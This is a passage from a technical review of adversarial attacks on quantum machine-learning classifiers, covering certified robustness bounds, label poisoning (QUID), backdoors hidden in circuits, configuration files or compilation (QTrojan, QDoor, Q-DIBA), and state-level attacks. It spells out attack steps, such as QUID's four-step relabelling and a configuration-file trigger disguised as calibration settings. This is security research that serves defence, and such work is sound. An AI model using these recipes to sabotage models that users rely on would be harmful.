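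Even in amplitude encoding, changing a few pixels can matter. If 10% of the pixels in a 784-pixel image are white and the rest are black, turning four black pixels white moves the encoded state by a trace distance of about 0.22.

### Small perturbations imply small margins

The limit on weak attacks also changes what the theorems on exponential vulnerability mean. If a two-class model's score is a probability, a change with trace distance T can flip the label only if the score was already within T of the threshold.

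Liu and Wittek's theorem implies that, for a 20-qubit classifier with a 5% error rate, half of all random states lie within 0.006 of a misclassified state. If a change of that size flips the predicted label, the original state gave that label with a probability of at most 0.506 per shot. A majority vote over 1,000 shots would then return the opposite label at least 35% of the time, even without an attacker. Getting the intended label 95% of the time would take about 19,000 shots.

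Conversely, if a classifier gives the same label in 95% of runs with 1,000 shots, its margin for that input is at least about 0.026. No attack with a trace distance below this margin can change the label that the exact probability would give. A classical layer after the measurement does not remove this limit, because if it magnifies a small difference in the measured averages, it also magnifies the shot noise.

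A simulator that calculates exact averages has no shot noise, so a label can be stable with a margin of one in a million. Attacks in such simulations may succeed with tiny changes to the state, but only on inputs that a quantum processor could not classify reliably even without an attack.

This weakens the claim that a large state space makes useful classifiers exponentially fragile, but it does not make them robust to small changes in images, which can add up to a large trace distance across many qubits. The limit of 2T also doesn't by itself give quantum classifiers an advantage over classical networks. Dividing all of a classical network's scores by 1,000 makes them change more slowly, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so the labels are just as easy to change. In noiseless simulations of quantum and classical models with matched numbers of parameters, Zhang and colleagues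 found no consistent difference in robustness.

### How much change an image can tolerate

Zhang and colleagues use a slightly tighter guarantee from earlier work on verifying quantum classifiers. It measures distance by infidelity, which is 0 for identical states and equals T² for pure states. If p₁ is the probability of the predicted class and p₂ that of its competitor, no state within an infidelity of

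R = ½(√p₁ − √p₂)²

has a different label. For probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, R is 0.2, which corresponds to a trace distance of 0.45. For 0.6 and 0.4, it is only 0.01, or a trace distance of 0.10.

Combining this formula with the limits for each encoding gives a guaranteed radius in pixel values. The next table shows how much every pixel can change before the guarantee ends, as a share of the range from black to white. It assumes that angle encoding maps this range to angles from 0 to π/2, and that the amplitude-encoded image has 10% white pixels and 90% black.

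| Encoding | Class probability 0.6 | Class probability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Angle, 9 features | 0.021 | 0.10 |
| Angle, 256 pixels | 0.004 | 0.019 |
| Angle, 784 pixels | 0.002 | 0.011 |
| Amplitude, any number of pixels | 0.032 | 0.14 |

One brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. For a 784-pixel image in angle encoding, the guarantee covers less than one step at a class probability of 0.6 and fewer than three at 0.9. The attack in Wendlinger and Tscharke's tutorial allowed changes of 0.1. The guarantee is a minimum, and a particular classifier may withstand much more.

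Amplitude encoding looks better in the table, but only if the class probabilities are equally high. In Nowmi and colleagues' experiments, a two-layer model with amplitude encoding kept only 30% of its original accuracy on handwritten digits under FGSM with ε = 0.01. They attribute this weakness to large movements of the quantum state. The classical layer that turned the measured averages into labels may also have contributed, because in a noiseless simulation such a layer can rely on very small differences. The size of the perturbation could be another reason, since a change of 0.01 in each of the 512 compressed features has a total length of 0.23, which is substantial if the whole input has length one.

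### Certificates on quantum hardware

The formula for R needs only the class probabilities, which a user can estimate by running the classifier repeatedly. *Verifying Adversarial Robustness in Quantum Machine Learning* (2026) uses this to certify classifiers on hardware without examining their circuits. *Certifying Adversarial Robustness of Quantum Classifiers under Known-Readout Query Access* (2026) adds an upper bound, also calculated from outcome statistics, so that the true radius lies between two known values. However, the upper bound concerns all quantum states, so a state that fools the classifier may exist at that distance even if no image encodes to it.

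Certificates may not cover every input. *Realizing Quantum Adversarial Defense on a Trapped-ion Quantum Processor* (2025) tested 100 images at a certification probability of 0.9 and assigned a radius of zero to those it could not certify.

Zhang and colleagues compared the guaranteed radius with real attacks on a superconducting processor. For ten letter images, the smallest successful attacks exceeded the guaranteed infidelity by only 0.003 on average, and the result for quantum data was almost the same. The team measured these distances on the output qubit, not on the encoded input, so the close match shows that the attacks moved the output almost directly to the threshold but gives little information about how much the image had to change.

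Designers can also try to reduce an attack's effect during encoding. Sanjaya, Parvatham and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled Steering-Based State Preparation for Adversarial-Robust Quantum Machine Learning*, replace the usual encoder with a procedure that steers each state towards a controlled intermediate state. They report that this improves accuracy under gradient-based attacks by up to 40.19% and keeps accuracy high on unaltered inputs. Steering too strongly would presumably be counterproductive, because pulling all states together also makes classes harder to distinguish and requires more shots.

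### Whether chaotic circuits can learn

A circuit that protects against universal attacks must also be trainable. Deeper random circuits scramble more, but strongly scrambling circuits often have barren plateaus, regions where the loss is almost flat. *Statistical Analysis of Quantum State Learning Process in Quantum Neural Networks* (2023) summarises earlier work showing that the variance of the gradient shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits if the initial circuit is random enough to match the Haar distribution in its averages and variances. For 20 qubits, a variance of 1/2²⁰ means a typical gradient of about 0.001, which takes on the order of a million shots to detect.

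Garcia, Bu and Jaffe (2021), in *Quantifying scrambling in quantum neural networks*, linked this problem to the OTOC. They studied circuits that learn to reproduce another quantum operation. When the target scrambles as much as possible and the circuit is still untrained, the average gradient of the loss is proportional to the gradient of the circuit's own OTOC. In their simulations, the OTOC barely changed with the trained angles once the circuit scrambled as much as possible, so training had almost no gradient to follow. They note that shallow circuits can avoid barren plateaus but typically scramble weakly.

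*Scrambling Ability of Quantum Neural Networks Architectures* (2020) compared several circuit designs on a quantum regression problem and on image classification, and found that the designs that scrambled more learned faster. Learning may benefit from spreading information between qubits but fail when the circuit behaves almost randomly. *Roadblocks and Opportunities in Quantum Algorithms* (2025), the report of a US workshop held in May 2024, lists as an open problem the search for training methods that maximise scrambling and still converge. A designer who stops at moderate scrambling to keep the circuit trainable may get only weak protection against both local and universal attacks.

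## The case that the encoder and the circuit are the real targets

A third view is that defenders should worry less about altered inputs than about false training labels, gates hidden in a downloaded circuit and compilers that change a model's behaviour. Razavi-Far and colleagues regard attacks on inputs and on readout as much the same for quantum and classical models, and attribute the larger attack surface of quantum models to their circuits and hardware. Nowmi and colleagues concluded from their experiments that the encoding stage is the most critical for security.

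The way people use quantum computers supports this view. Few users own one. A typical user downloads a circuit designed by experts, compiles it using the provider's configuration file and runs it on the provider's machine, so several other people handle the model. The limits based on trace distance don't protect against an attacker who changes the model itself or what it learns.

### Poisoned labels

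In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with the training data. *Hardening Quantum Machine Learning Against Adversaries* (2017) defined an early quantum version, in which the attacker replaces a fraction of the training vectors. *Adversarial Data Poisoning Attacks on Quantum Machine Learning in the NISQ Era* (Kundu and Ghosh, 2024) introduced QUID ("quantum indiscriminate data poisoning"), which changes some of the training labels but not the inputs. Its goal is to lower overall accuracy rather than cause a particular error.

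The QUID attacker needs the training data and the encoding circuit, but doesn't need to know the trained part of the circuit or the training method. The attack has four steps:

1. Divide the training set into a part to keep and a part to poison.
2. Calculate the density matrix of each encoded input. A density matrix is a general description of a quantum state that also covers noisy states.
3. For each input in the second part, calculate its average distance from the clean states of each class.
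4. Replace its label with that of the most distant class.

This works only if the encoded states reflect the classes before training. Kundu and Ghosh checked this by giving each input the label of the nearest class instead. On four-class datasets, this label was correct for 92% of handwritten digits, 91% of clothing images, 86% of letters and 75% of characters in an old Japanese script.

Kundu and Ghosh's main experiments used four-qubit circuits and images compressed to eight numbers. In a noiseless simulation, poisoning half the labels reduced accuracy on digits from 94.3% to 43.9%, while randomly changing the same number of labels reduced it only to 91.6%. They also tried a classical defence that trains several models on different parts of the data. It raised accuracy on the poisoned digits only to 49.3% and lowered accuracy on letters.

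### How quantum the distance is

QUID uses the Frobenius distance, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between the entries of two matrices. For two pure states with density matrices ρ = |ψ⟩⟨ψ| and σ = |φ⟩⟨φ|, multiplying out gives

‖ρ − σ‖² = tr(ρ²) + tr(σ²) − 2 tr(ρσ) = 2 − 2|⟨ψ|φ⟩|²

because tr(ρ²) is 1 for any pure state and tr(ρσ) is the squared overlap. The Frobenius distance between pure states is therefore √2 times the trace distance, and both distances lead QUID to the same labels. Kundu and Ghosh chose the Frobenius distance largely because it took less than a quarter of the computing time.

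With amplitude encoding, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two data vectors. For the inputs (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0), the cosine is 0.6 and the squared distance is 2 − 2 × 0.36 = 1.28. Cosine similarity is standard in classical data analysis, and an ordinary computer can calculate it for two normalised lists of 512 numbers with 512 multiplications.

The square is the one quantum feature left in this calculation. Two vectors that point in opposite directions have a cosine of −1, but they encode the same quantum state, so QUID assigns them a distance of zero. This matters when preprocessing produces negative numbers, as principal component analysis (a common data compression method) does. The trained circuit also gives the same output for opposite vectors, so the squared cosine reflects which inputs the model can distinguish better than the plain cosine does.

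Angle encoding is almost as simple. If each feature x sets amplitudes cos x and sin x, the squared overlap of two inputs is the product of cos²(xᵢ − yᵢ) over all features. For these two encoders without noise, the attacker doesn't need to reconstruct density matrices on hardware. Kundu and Ghosh consider the main limitation of QUID to be the work this reconstruction takes, which grows exponentially with the number of qubits. A quantum processor would be useful only for encoders that classical computers can't simulate.

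QUID relies on the encoder, but with amplitude encoding an attacker could calculate the same false labels for a classical network trained on the same vectors. Neither Kundu and Ghosh nor Nowmi and colleagues report how much damage those labels would do to a classical network, so their results can't show that quantum models are especially vulnerable to them. Vulnerability may also depend on the type of quantum model. *Quantum Error Propagation* (2024) adapts QUID to support-vector machines, which classify inputs by their similarity to training examples, and argues that the quantum version resists poisoning.

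### Why random flipping is a weak control

Both teams compare QUID with random label flipping, which is surprisingly harmless when there are many classes. Suppose an attacker changes a share p of the labels and spreads the false ones evenly over the other k − 1 classes. Among similar inputs, the true label remains the most common as long as

1 − p > p/(k − 1), or p < 1 − 1/k

This threshold is 75% for four classes, 90% for ten and about 96% for 23. If half the labels in a ten-class dataset are random errors, the correct label still has a 50% share and each wrong label has less than 6%. A model that learns the most common label for each kind of input therefore loses little accuracy.

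QUID tends to give similar inputs the same false label. If all poisoned examples of one class receive the same label, that label becomes the most common as soon as p exceeds 50%. Kundu and Ghosh's results for four digits, from a simulation with noise, fit this pattern:

| Share of labels poisoned | Accuracy, random flipping | Accuracy, QUID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| 10% | 93.0% | 92.6% |
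| 30% | 92.3% | 82.3% |
| 50% | 89.9% | 31.6% |
| 70% | 53.3% | 1.0% |

An accuracy of 1% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which means that the model has learned the false labels well.

Much of QUID's advantage may therefore come from relabelling consistently rather than from knowing the encoder. A stricter control would relabel each class as one fixed but arbitrary other class, which requires knowing only the labels. If QUID did no more damage than this control, knowing the encoder would add nothing to the attack. *FGSM Attack Transferability from Simulation to Quantum Hardware in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses a fixed relabelling of this kind, in which a malicious data supplier relabels 5% to 15% of the hostile network traffic as benign without knowing anything about the model.

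### Gates around the encoder

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays inactive until triggered. *QTrojan* (Chu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) places one in the circuit itself, adding gates before and after an angle encoder so that the circuit ignores its input.

The state of a qubit corresponds to a point on a sphere, and a rotation moves every point except the two on its own axis. The method's first set of extra gates moves each qubit onto the axis of the encoder's rotation, so the encoder has no effect, whatever the feature's value. The second set then puts the qubit into a state the attacker chooses. The trained part of the circuit therefore receives the same state for every image and gives every image the same label.

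The trigger is a few lines, disguised as calibration settings, in the configuration file that users download before each compilation. Without these lines, the extra gates do nothing. The backdoor also survives retraining on clean data, because the user doesn't train the added gates.

Chu and colleagues tested QTrojan in 16-qubit simulations. With the backdoor off, accuracy matched that of a clean model, at 98.25% for two digits and 58.6% for four. With it on, the classifier assigned every image in both tasks to the target class.

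*QDoor* (2023) points out that a model that suddenly gives every input the same label is easy to notice. In that paper's tests, QTrojan also failed on a model with amplitude encoding, where rotating single qubits before the encoder doesn't cancel the data.

Bhowmik, Humble and Thapliyal (2025), in *Quantum Properties Trojans (QuPTs) for Attacking Quantum Neural Networks*, also add gates, but to degrade a model rather than choose its answers. Their most damaging attack lowered the accuracy of a two-class model by 23%.

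### Backdoors that compilation activates

Before a circuit can run, a compiler must translate it into gates the processor supports. Many compilers use approximate synthesis, which accepts a small deviation from the original circuit in return for fewer two-qubit gates, the most error-prone kind. In one example from *QDoor*, this cut the number of two-qubit gates from 32 to 16 and made the classifier more accurate on both processors tested.

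The user therefore has two slightly different versions of the same model, before and after compilation. *QDoor* trains them to behave differently. The original version classifies all inputs correctly, including those with a trigger, so examining only the downloaded circuit doesn't reveal the attack. The compiled version assigns inputs with the trigger to the attacker's target class.

On a task with two digits, the uncompiled model was 96.4% accurate, and the attack success rate was 0%. After compilation, the success rate was 100% on one IBM processor and 92.6% on a noisier one. With four digits, the success rates were 69% and 63%, respectively.

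The attacker has to anticipate the compiler's search method, the processor's gates and roughly how much deviation the user will allow. The allowed deviation can vary fairly widely on the less noisy processor, where values between 0.001 and 0.1 activated the backdoor, but only two of the tested values worked on the noisier one. *QDoor* itself suggests a fairly simple countermeasure, which is for users to test the circuit after compilation instead of before.

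This attack is quantum-native because it depends on compilation, though classical networks can have similar backdoors that activate when a user rounds the weights to lower precision. In related work on quantum optimisation circuits, *QNBAD* (Chu, Lou and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor induced by hardware noise that targets a method for correcting such noise.

### Triggers in the training data

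Most classical backdoors come from poisoned data. The attacker adds a small pattern to some training images and labels them as the target class, and the model learns to associate the pattern with that class. Chu and colleagues found that small quantum models learn this association poorly. On four digits, such an attack lowered clean accuracy from 58.6% to 43% and succeeded only 69% of the time.

*A backdoor attack against quantum neural networks with limited information* (Huang and Zhang, 2023) presents a method that poisons only a small part of the data and requires less knowledge of the model. In the version that Nowmi and colleagues tested, the attacker trains a substitute model with the same architecture and uses its gradients to find one perturbation that pushes many inputs towards the target class. The attacker then adds this perturbation to training examples that already belong to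 that class. Checking the labels does not reveal the attack, because they all remain correct.

Using the same trigger for every input makes a backdoor easier to find. One classical defence searches for a small change that makes the model assign all inputs to the same class, and another looks for unusual features shared among the training examples. *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack Against Quantum Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents Q-DIBA, an attack that avoids this weakness by using a separate neural network to generate a different trigger for each input. Training also teaches the model to classify an image correctly when it carries a trigger made for another image, so that each trigger works only on its own input.

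Measurement makes such a trigger generator difficult to train. An eight-qubit state has 256 amplitudes, but a classifier that measures each qubit once per shot typically reduces it to eight averages, which provide little information for training the generator. Q-DIBA therefore compares the states before measurement. It compares averages over groups of clean and triggered inputs because single states vary too much between inputs.

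Zhang and colleagues report that their attack often succeeds on images of digits and clothing, and that it withstands visual inspection, a search for unusual features and further training on clean data. In a simulator, the attacker can read quantum states directly, but on hardware they would have to estimate the states from many measurements during training. The attacker must also control the entire training process, so the results apply mainly to cases where the training provider is dishonest.

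### A replication on nine qubits

Most of these attacks succeeded on tasks with two or four classes. Nowmi and colleagues repeated QUID, QTrojan and the Huang and Zhang backdoor on larger tasks. They simulated nine-qubit classifiers for ten handwritten digits and for 23 classes of Android malware, and averaged the results of three runs. The circuits had 2 to 50 layers and took nine features with angle encoding or 512 with amplitude encoding. In the noisy tests, each gate had a 1% probability of a depolarising error, which randomises the state of the qubits it acts on.

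For QUID and the backdoors, the training sets contained 700 examples per class. With half the labels poisoned, QUID reduced the relative accuracy of the amplitude-encoded models to between 0.09 and 0.26 in tests without noise. Multiplying these ratios by the clean accuracies gives the absolute figures:

| Amplitude-encoded model | Clean | With QUID | Clean, with noise | With QUID and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
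| Digits, 2 layers | 46% | 12% | 18% | 14% |
| Digits, 10 layers | 61% | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| Digits, 50 layers | 84% | 15% | 16% | 10% |
| Malware, 2 layers | 34% | 7% | 8% | 4% |
| Malware, 10 layers | 46% | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Malware, 50 layers | 56% | 5% | 8% | 4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on digits and about 4% on malware, so the attack left the models little better than chance. Angle-encoded models did no better, with relative accuracies between 0.10 and 0.22.

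Randomly flipping half the labels left the amplitude-encoded models with a relative accuracy of at least 0.92. This control is weak, and the random-flipping experiments also used the full datasets, where having more examples per class makes it easier for a model to average out random errors. Kundu and Ghosh's comparison is cleaner because both attacks used the same data.

A classical network lost about half its accuracy under the same random flipping. Nowmi and colleagues attribute the quantum models' smaller loss partly to their lower starting accuracy and to the compression of their inputs. Memorisation may also contribute. A network with enough capacity to memorise its training labels would reproduce the false half as well, and would then be wrong on roughly half of new inputs. A small quantum model may lack that capacity.

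At lower poisoning rates, QUID also did much more damage than in the original experiments. With 30% of labels poisoned, relative accuracy for amplitude encoding was 0.21 to 0.30, compared with 0.97 for Kundu and Ghosh's noiseless digit model. Since 70% of the labels were still correct, false labels shouldn't have outnumbered true ones within any class.

A change to the algorithm may explain this. To save computing time, Nowmi and colleagues measured each input's distance from a single prototype state per class instead of from all its members. If the prototype ρ̄ is the average of the class's density matrices, the squared distance of an input state |ψ⟩ is

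1 + tr(ρ̄²) − 2⟨ψ|ρ̄|ψ⟩

The middle term is larger for classes whose members resemble each other. A compact class, such as the digit 1, would therefore look distant from most inputs and receive many of the false labels. A weak model might then predict that class for almost every input, which would also explain why the accuracies are so close to chance.

Nowmi and colleagues tested *Q-Detection* (2025), a defence that gives less weight to training examples that look poisoned. With 30% of labels poisoned, it raised the relative accuracy of the ten-layer angle-encoded malware model from 0.38 to 0.60. It helped much less when 50% of labels were poisoned or when the model used amplitude encoding.

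### Why the two backdoors fared so differently

QTrojan, which had succeeded every time in the original paper, had a success rate of at most 17% on digits and 7% on malware without noise. Most results were close to or below chance. Nowmi and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes, which means the forced state competes with more alternatives.

However, the success rates suggest that the attack did not fully override the input. If every image produced the same quantum state, every image would receive the same label, and each simulated run would have a success rate of either 0% or 100%. The average of three runs could then only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, but the best result was 17.12%. Re-uploading is a likely reason, because the angle-encoded models in this study enter the data again in later layers, where the qubits no longer start in the state 0 and the added gates can't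 move them onto the encoder's axis.

For a complete override, the attacker would also have to know which final state the trained circuit assigns to the target class, but the replication used one fixed angle throughout. An arbitrary state would reach the target class in only about one case in ten. The replication therefore shows that QTrojan doesn't carry over to other circuits without adjustment, but not that ten classes are enough to defeat it.

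The Huang and Zhang backdoor did much better. On amplitude-encoded models without noise, it succeeded 97% to 100% of the time when the attacker altered at least 30% of the target class, and accuracy on clean inputs hardly fell. Altering a tenth of the target class, or about 70 of the 7,000 training images, gave success rates of 96% to 98% on digits but only 45% to 64% on malware. QUID's worst damage required changing thousands of labels. Angle encoding was usually more resistant to the backdoor, which succeeded 28% to 64% of the time on malware when the attacker altered at least 30% of the class.

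Some of this success may not come from poisoning. The trigger is an optimised perturbation that already pushes inputs towards the target class on a similar model, so it might also fool an unpoisoned classifier. The malware results show that poisoning matters, because success rose steeply with the number of altered examples. For digits, success was already near its maximum at the lowest setting, so separating the two effects would require testing the same trigger on a clean model.

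### Whether noise is a defence

Nowmi and colleagues conclude that noise weakens QUID on amplitude-encoded models but often leaves the Huang and Zhang backdoor intact. Their explanation is that QUID depends on patterns in the encoded states, which noise disrupts, while the backdoor is stored in the trained weights.

The claim about QUID rests on relative accuracy, which rose to between 0.52 and 0.78 under noise with half the labels poisoned. But as the table above shows, it rose because noise had already made the clean models much less accurate. The absolute accuracy of the poisoned models was mostly lower with noise than without it. Noise during testing also can't remove false labels that the attacker planted before training.

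Some of the noisy results for amplitude encoding are hard to interpret. Under noise, the two-layer malware model with a backdoor had an accuracy of about 35%, against 7.5% for the clean model. The backdoored model's accuracy was almost exactly the same without noise. Nowmi and colleagues note that the clean baseline had collapsed and say that the cause needs further study. The clean tests may have applied noise to the gates that load the data, while the backdoor tests did not. Loading a general list of 512 real numbers takes about 500 two-qubit gates, and with a 1% error rate per gate, fewer than 1% of runs would be free of errors.

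Shallow angle-encoded models give clearer evidence because they still work under noise. With two layers, clean accuracy on digits was about 42% with or without noise. QUID reduced it to 22% of that level without noise and 27% with noise, while the backdoor's success rate was 97.5% without noise and 96.4% with it. Noise made little difference to either attack. In deeper circuits, noise sometimes stopped the backdoor while leaving the model usable. On the ten-layer malware model, the backdoor's success rate fell from 63% to 4%, while clean accuracy stayed at the level of an unpoisoned model.

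Kundu and Ghosh found that noise made QUID more damaging. With half the labels poisoned, noise lowered accuracy from 43.9% to 31.6% on digits and from 31.9% to 7.9% on clothing. They trained their models under noise, so the models could adapt to it and stayed accurate when the data were clean, whereas Nowmi and colleagues trained their clean baselines without noise. The two studies give users little reason to rely on noise as protection.

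### Who could carry out these attacks

The strength of this third view depends on whether attackers can get the access they need. QUID assumes that the user sends labelled training data to a cloud provider. Kundu and Ghosh acknowledge that users currently send encoded inputs one at a time, but expect a more efficient system to replace this. Under the current arrangement, the labels can stay on the user's computer, where a dishonest provider can't change them. A data supplier could still poison them, but would have to learn or guess the encoder.

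An attacker with privileged access often also has simpler options. A provider that runs the classifier, for example, can return false answers without changing the circuit or the data. Specialised attacks are therefore worthwhile mainly when they are harder to detect. QUID at its most effective leaves a model that fails any test on clean data, so it suits a saboteur or a provider that wants to sell more training time, but not an attacker who needs to stay undetected. QTrojan, QDoor and the trigger-based backdoors pass such tests and could remain in use for much longer.

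Outsiders who can't reach the data, the circuit or the compiler would have to interfere through shared hardware, for example by crosstalk. Many precautions against other attackers are ordinary. Users can keep a copy of their labels, verify the origin of circuits and configuration files, and test the compiled model on their own data. These checks would expose QUID and make QTrojan and QDoor harder, but they would not reliably find a backdoor whose trigger the user has never seen.

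## Whether attacks on quantum states are stronger than attacks on input data

The theorems on exponential vulnerability assume an attacker who can turn an encoded state into any nearby state, while in most experiments the attacker can change only pixels. If a circuit encodes its data once, a state-level attacker could also choose any state that an altered image produces, so at the same trace distance the best state-level attack is at least as strong as the best data-level attack. How much stronger it is depends on the encoding, and an attacker with access to the state may have simpler options.

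### How a state-level attack is built

Lu and colleagues gave the basic recipe in 2020. The attacker inserts a small unitary operation U between the encoder and the trained circuit, keeps the circuit's parameters fixed, and searches for the U that makes the loss as large as possible. In practice, U is a set of gates with adjustable angles:

1. Set the angles close to zero, so that the added gates do almost nothing.
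2. Estimate how each angle affects the loss. For common gates, the attacker can run the circuit with the angle raised by π/2 and again with it lowered by π/2. Half the difference between the two measured averages is the exact derivative.
3. Move every angle in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the state has moved too far from the original, pull it back, then repeat from step 2.

The gates may entangle qubits across the whole register, or they may only rotate single qubits. Single-qubit rotations are much easier to carry out in a laboratory but can reach far fewer states.

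Researchers limit the size of the attack in several ways. Lu and colleagues kept U close to the operation that changes nothing. Razavi-Far and colleagues describe a version of PGD that brings the state back within a permitted trace distance after every step, and another method that penalises larger changes by adding the trace distance to the quantity being minimised. Other attacks constrain the fidelity F, here the squared overlap of the two states. A fidelity of 0.90 corresponds to a trace distance of about 0.32.

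An attacker who can change the quantum state directly can calculate an attack on a simple classifier without searching for one. Suppose a noiseless two-class model reads one of the encoded qubits and gives the correct class a probability of 0.8. The state then has a part that leads to the correct answer and a part that leads to the wrong one, with lengths √0.8 and √0.2. Rotating the state until both parts are equally long brings it to the threshold, at a trace distance of 0.316. This distance equals the radius R that certificates guarantee, and *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* likewise notes that a bound of this kind is optimal for two classes. An attacker who can change only the image must move the state at least this far, and may have to move it further.

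### States that no image encodes

Amplitude encoding turns every altered image into an altered state, but many altered states don't correspond to any image, because they have negative or complex amplitudes and pixel values are nonnegative real numbers. Lu and colleagues treat a change to the data as equivalent to a change to the state, which is true only in the direction from data to state.

For example, an attacker could multiply the second amplitude of the earlier input (0.6, 0.8) by the imaginary unit i, which gives the state (0.6, 0.8i). A direct measurement gives the same probabilities as before, 0.36 and 0.64. But if the trained circuit applies a Hadamard gate first, the probability of 0 falls from 0.98 to 0.50. No change to the two pixel values can produce this state. With angle encoding, input changes miss even more of the states an attacker could otherwise reach, because the encoding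 leaves the qubits unentangled and most operations on several qubits entangle them.

When a classifier re-uploads its input data, an altered image changes several parts of the circuit, while a unitary inserted at one point changes the state only there. Neither attack can then reproduce every effect of the other, so the ordering at the start of this section no longer holds.

### The first attacks on phases of matter

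Lu and colleagues simulated attacks on handwritten digits, simulated images of cold-atom clouds, and quantum states. Both sets of images were amplitude-encoded. The attack on the whole register changed each amplitude separately, so for the images it was close to an ordinary pixel attack.

The cold-atom pictures came from a model with topological phases, which differ in a global property of the system that small local changes do not alter. Lu and colleagues expected a classifier of these phases to be harder to fool, but accuracy fell from around 90% to 31.6% at an average fidelity of 0.988, or a trace distance of about 0.11. A one-step attack with a fidelity of 0.952 reduced accuracy to 6.3%. The classifier had learned from the pictures, so its output did not have to be as stable as the property it was meant to detect.

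The quantum data were the lowest-energy states of a chain of eight magnetic spins. The chain is ferromagnetic in a weak magnetic field and paramagnetic in a strong one, and the classifier told the two phases apart with about 98% accuracy. Ten attack steps reduced the accuracy to zero, even for states far from the phase transition.

These answers are less clearly wrong than misclassifications of altered images. The label "ferromagnetic" describes the lowest-energy state at a given field strength, and an altered state is generally not the lowest-energy state at any field strength. Lu and colleagues assume that the altered state keeps its original label, which is reasonable for small changes but harder to defend for large ones.

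Attackers who could only rotate single qubits did much worse than those who could choose any state, as the theorems assume an attacker can. On the digits 1 and 9, five steps of the unrestricted attack reduced accuracy to zero with an average fidelity above 0.73. After six steps of the single-qubit attack, accuracy was still about 14%, although the fidelity had dropped to 0.2, a trace distance of roughly 0.9.

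### One change for every input

The attacks discussed so far were each tailored to a single input. In *Generating Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Quantum Classifiers*, Anil, Vinod and Narayan (2024) built universal attacks on both input data and quantum states, which makes their work the closest early comparison of the two.

For the data-level attack, an ordinary neural network with three hidden layers turns random numbers into a 256-pixel pattern. The attacker scales the pattern to the permitted size, adds it to every training image, and trains the network to raise the classifier's loss. After training, the attacker needs no further access to the classifier. Anil and colleagues tested the method on images of digits and clothing, with classifiers of 10 to 60 layers. As the permitted change per pixel grew, the share of misclassified images levelled off at about 50% with two classes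 and 75% with four, as one would expect if the pattern pushed every image into the same class.

Anil and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently large pattern always has this effect, because normalisation then leaves little of the original image. For 256 pixels, their theorem requires a pattern about 1,000 times as long as the image vector, because the proof uses a very loose bound on how much probabilities can change. With the tighter bound set by trace distance, a pattern twice as long as the image vector is enough if the classifier is certain about the pattern, and one five times as long is enough if the classifier gives the pattern's class a probability of 0.7 against 0.3. Even these shorter patterns largely replace the image, so the theorem does not cover slight alterations.

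For the state-level attack, a second quantum circuit takes the place of the neural network. It acts on the encoded state, and its training loss has two parts:

L = L_fool + α(1 − F)²

The first part rewards misclassification, and the second penalises low fidelity. A larger α produces a weaker attack that moves the states less. Anil and colleagues compared this circuit with an earlier method that uses one layer of small single-qubit rotations. They tested both on 10-layer classifiers for the magnetic phases and for digits reduced to 64 pixels.

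| Minimum average fidelity | Trace distance (approx.) | Phases: one layer | Phases: trained circuit | Digits: one layer | Digits: trained circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 6.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 13.4% | 54.9% | 0% | 36.7% |
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 23.3% | 54.9% | 0.2% | 55.0% |

*Share of correctly classified inputs that the attack caused the model to misclassify, from Anil and colleagues.*

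The digits resisted universal attacks at fidelities where tailored attacks succeed. Lu and colleagues' one-step attack caused every image of a 1 or a 9 to be misclassified at an average fidelity of 0.90, though with larger images and a different classifier. Most of this gap probably arises because a universal attack must use one operation for all inputs.

The strong results also needed deep attack circuits, with 30 layers for the magnetic phases and 200 for the digits. Anil and colleagues chose the depth so that the number of trained angles roughly matched the square of the number of amplitudes. For 256-pixel images, their rule gives more than 2,700 layers, whereas adding a fixed pattern to the pixels needs no quantum gates.

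We can't tell from these experiments which kind of attack is stronger, because the pixel attacks used 256-pixel images and a limit on the change to each pixel, while the state attacks used 64-pixel images and a limit on fidelity.

### The experiment on ten superconducting qubits

All of these results came from simulations. In *Experimental quantum adversarial learning with programmable superconducting qubits* (2022), Ren, Li and colleagues carried out both kinds of attack on a real processor, using ten of its 36 qubits and circuits of up to 60 layers.

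Ren and colleagues' first classifier distinguished magnetic resonance images of hands from images of breasts. Each image had 256 pixels, which entered the circuit as rotation angles among the trained gates. The classifier was 97% accurate on 100 test images. The team calculated altered images on an ordinary computer and ran them on the quantum processor, which misclassified every one. The attack therefore worked despite the difference between an ideal simulation and a noisy device. It was a data-level attack because it changed only the pixels.

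The second classifier's data were quantum from the start. The team put the qubits in an alternating pattern of 0s and 1s and let them interact for 400 nanoseconds. With weak disorder, the pattern spreads out and disappears (the "thermal" phase), while with strong disorder it persists (the "localised" phase). The trained classifier distinguished the two phases almost perfectly.

Ren and colleagues attacked the classifier by applying three small rotations to each qubit before the interaction began, adjusting the 30 angles using gradients measured on the processor. The classifier had correctly labelled all 20 states for which they reported results. After the attack, it mislabelled all ten localised states and half of the thermal ones, reducing its accuracy to 25%.

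The limit on this attack was loose. Each angle could be as large as 0.5, and two of the three rotations on a qubit can add up. If the attacker uses the full range on all ten qubits, the trace distance reaches about 0.96, which makes the altered state almost perfectly distinguishable from the original. The interaction that follows does not change this distance. Ren and colleagues instead checked each qubit's probability of being in state 1, and found that the two phases still looked clearly different. That supports keeping the original labels, but it doesn't show that the states had moved only slightly. The experiment shows that local state-level attacks work on hardware, but it provides little evidence about the tiny perturbations in the theorems.

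### What later comparisons measured

Work from 2025 and 2026 has compared the two kinds of attack more often, but mostly under unequal conditions. In *Trustworthy Quantum Machine Learning*, gradient attacks on the inputs lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points at ε = 0.204, while changes to the quantum state lowered it by only 1.0, but those changes were the random noise mentioned earlier.

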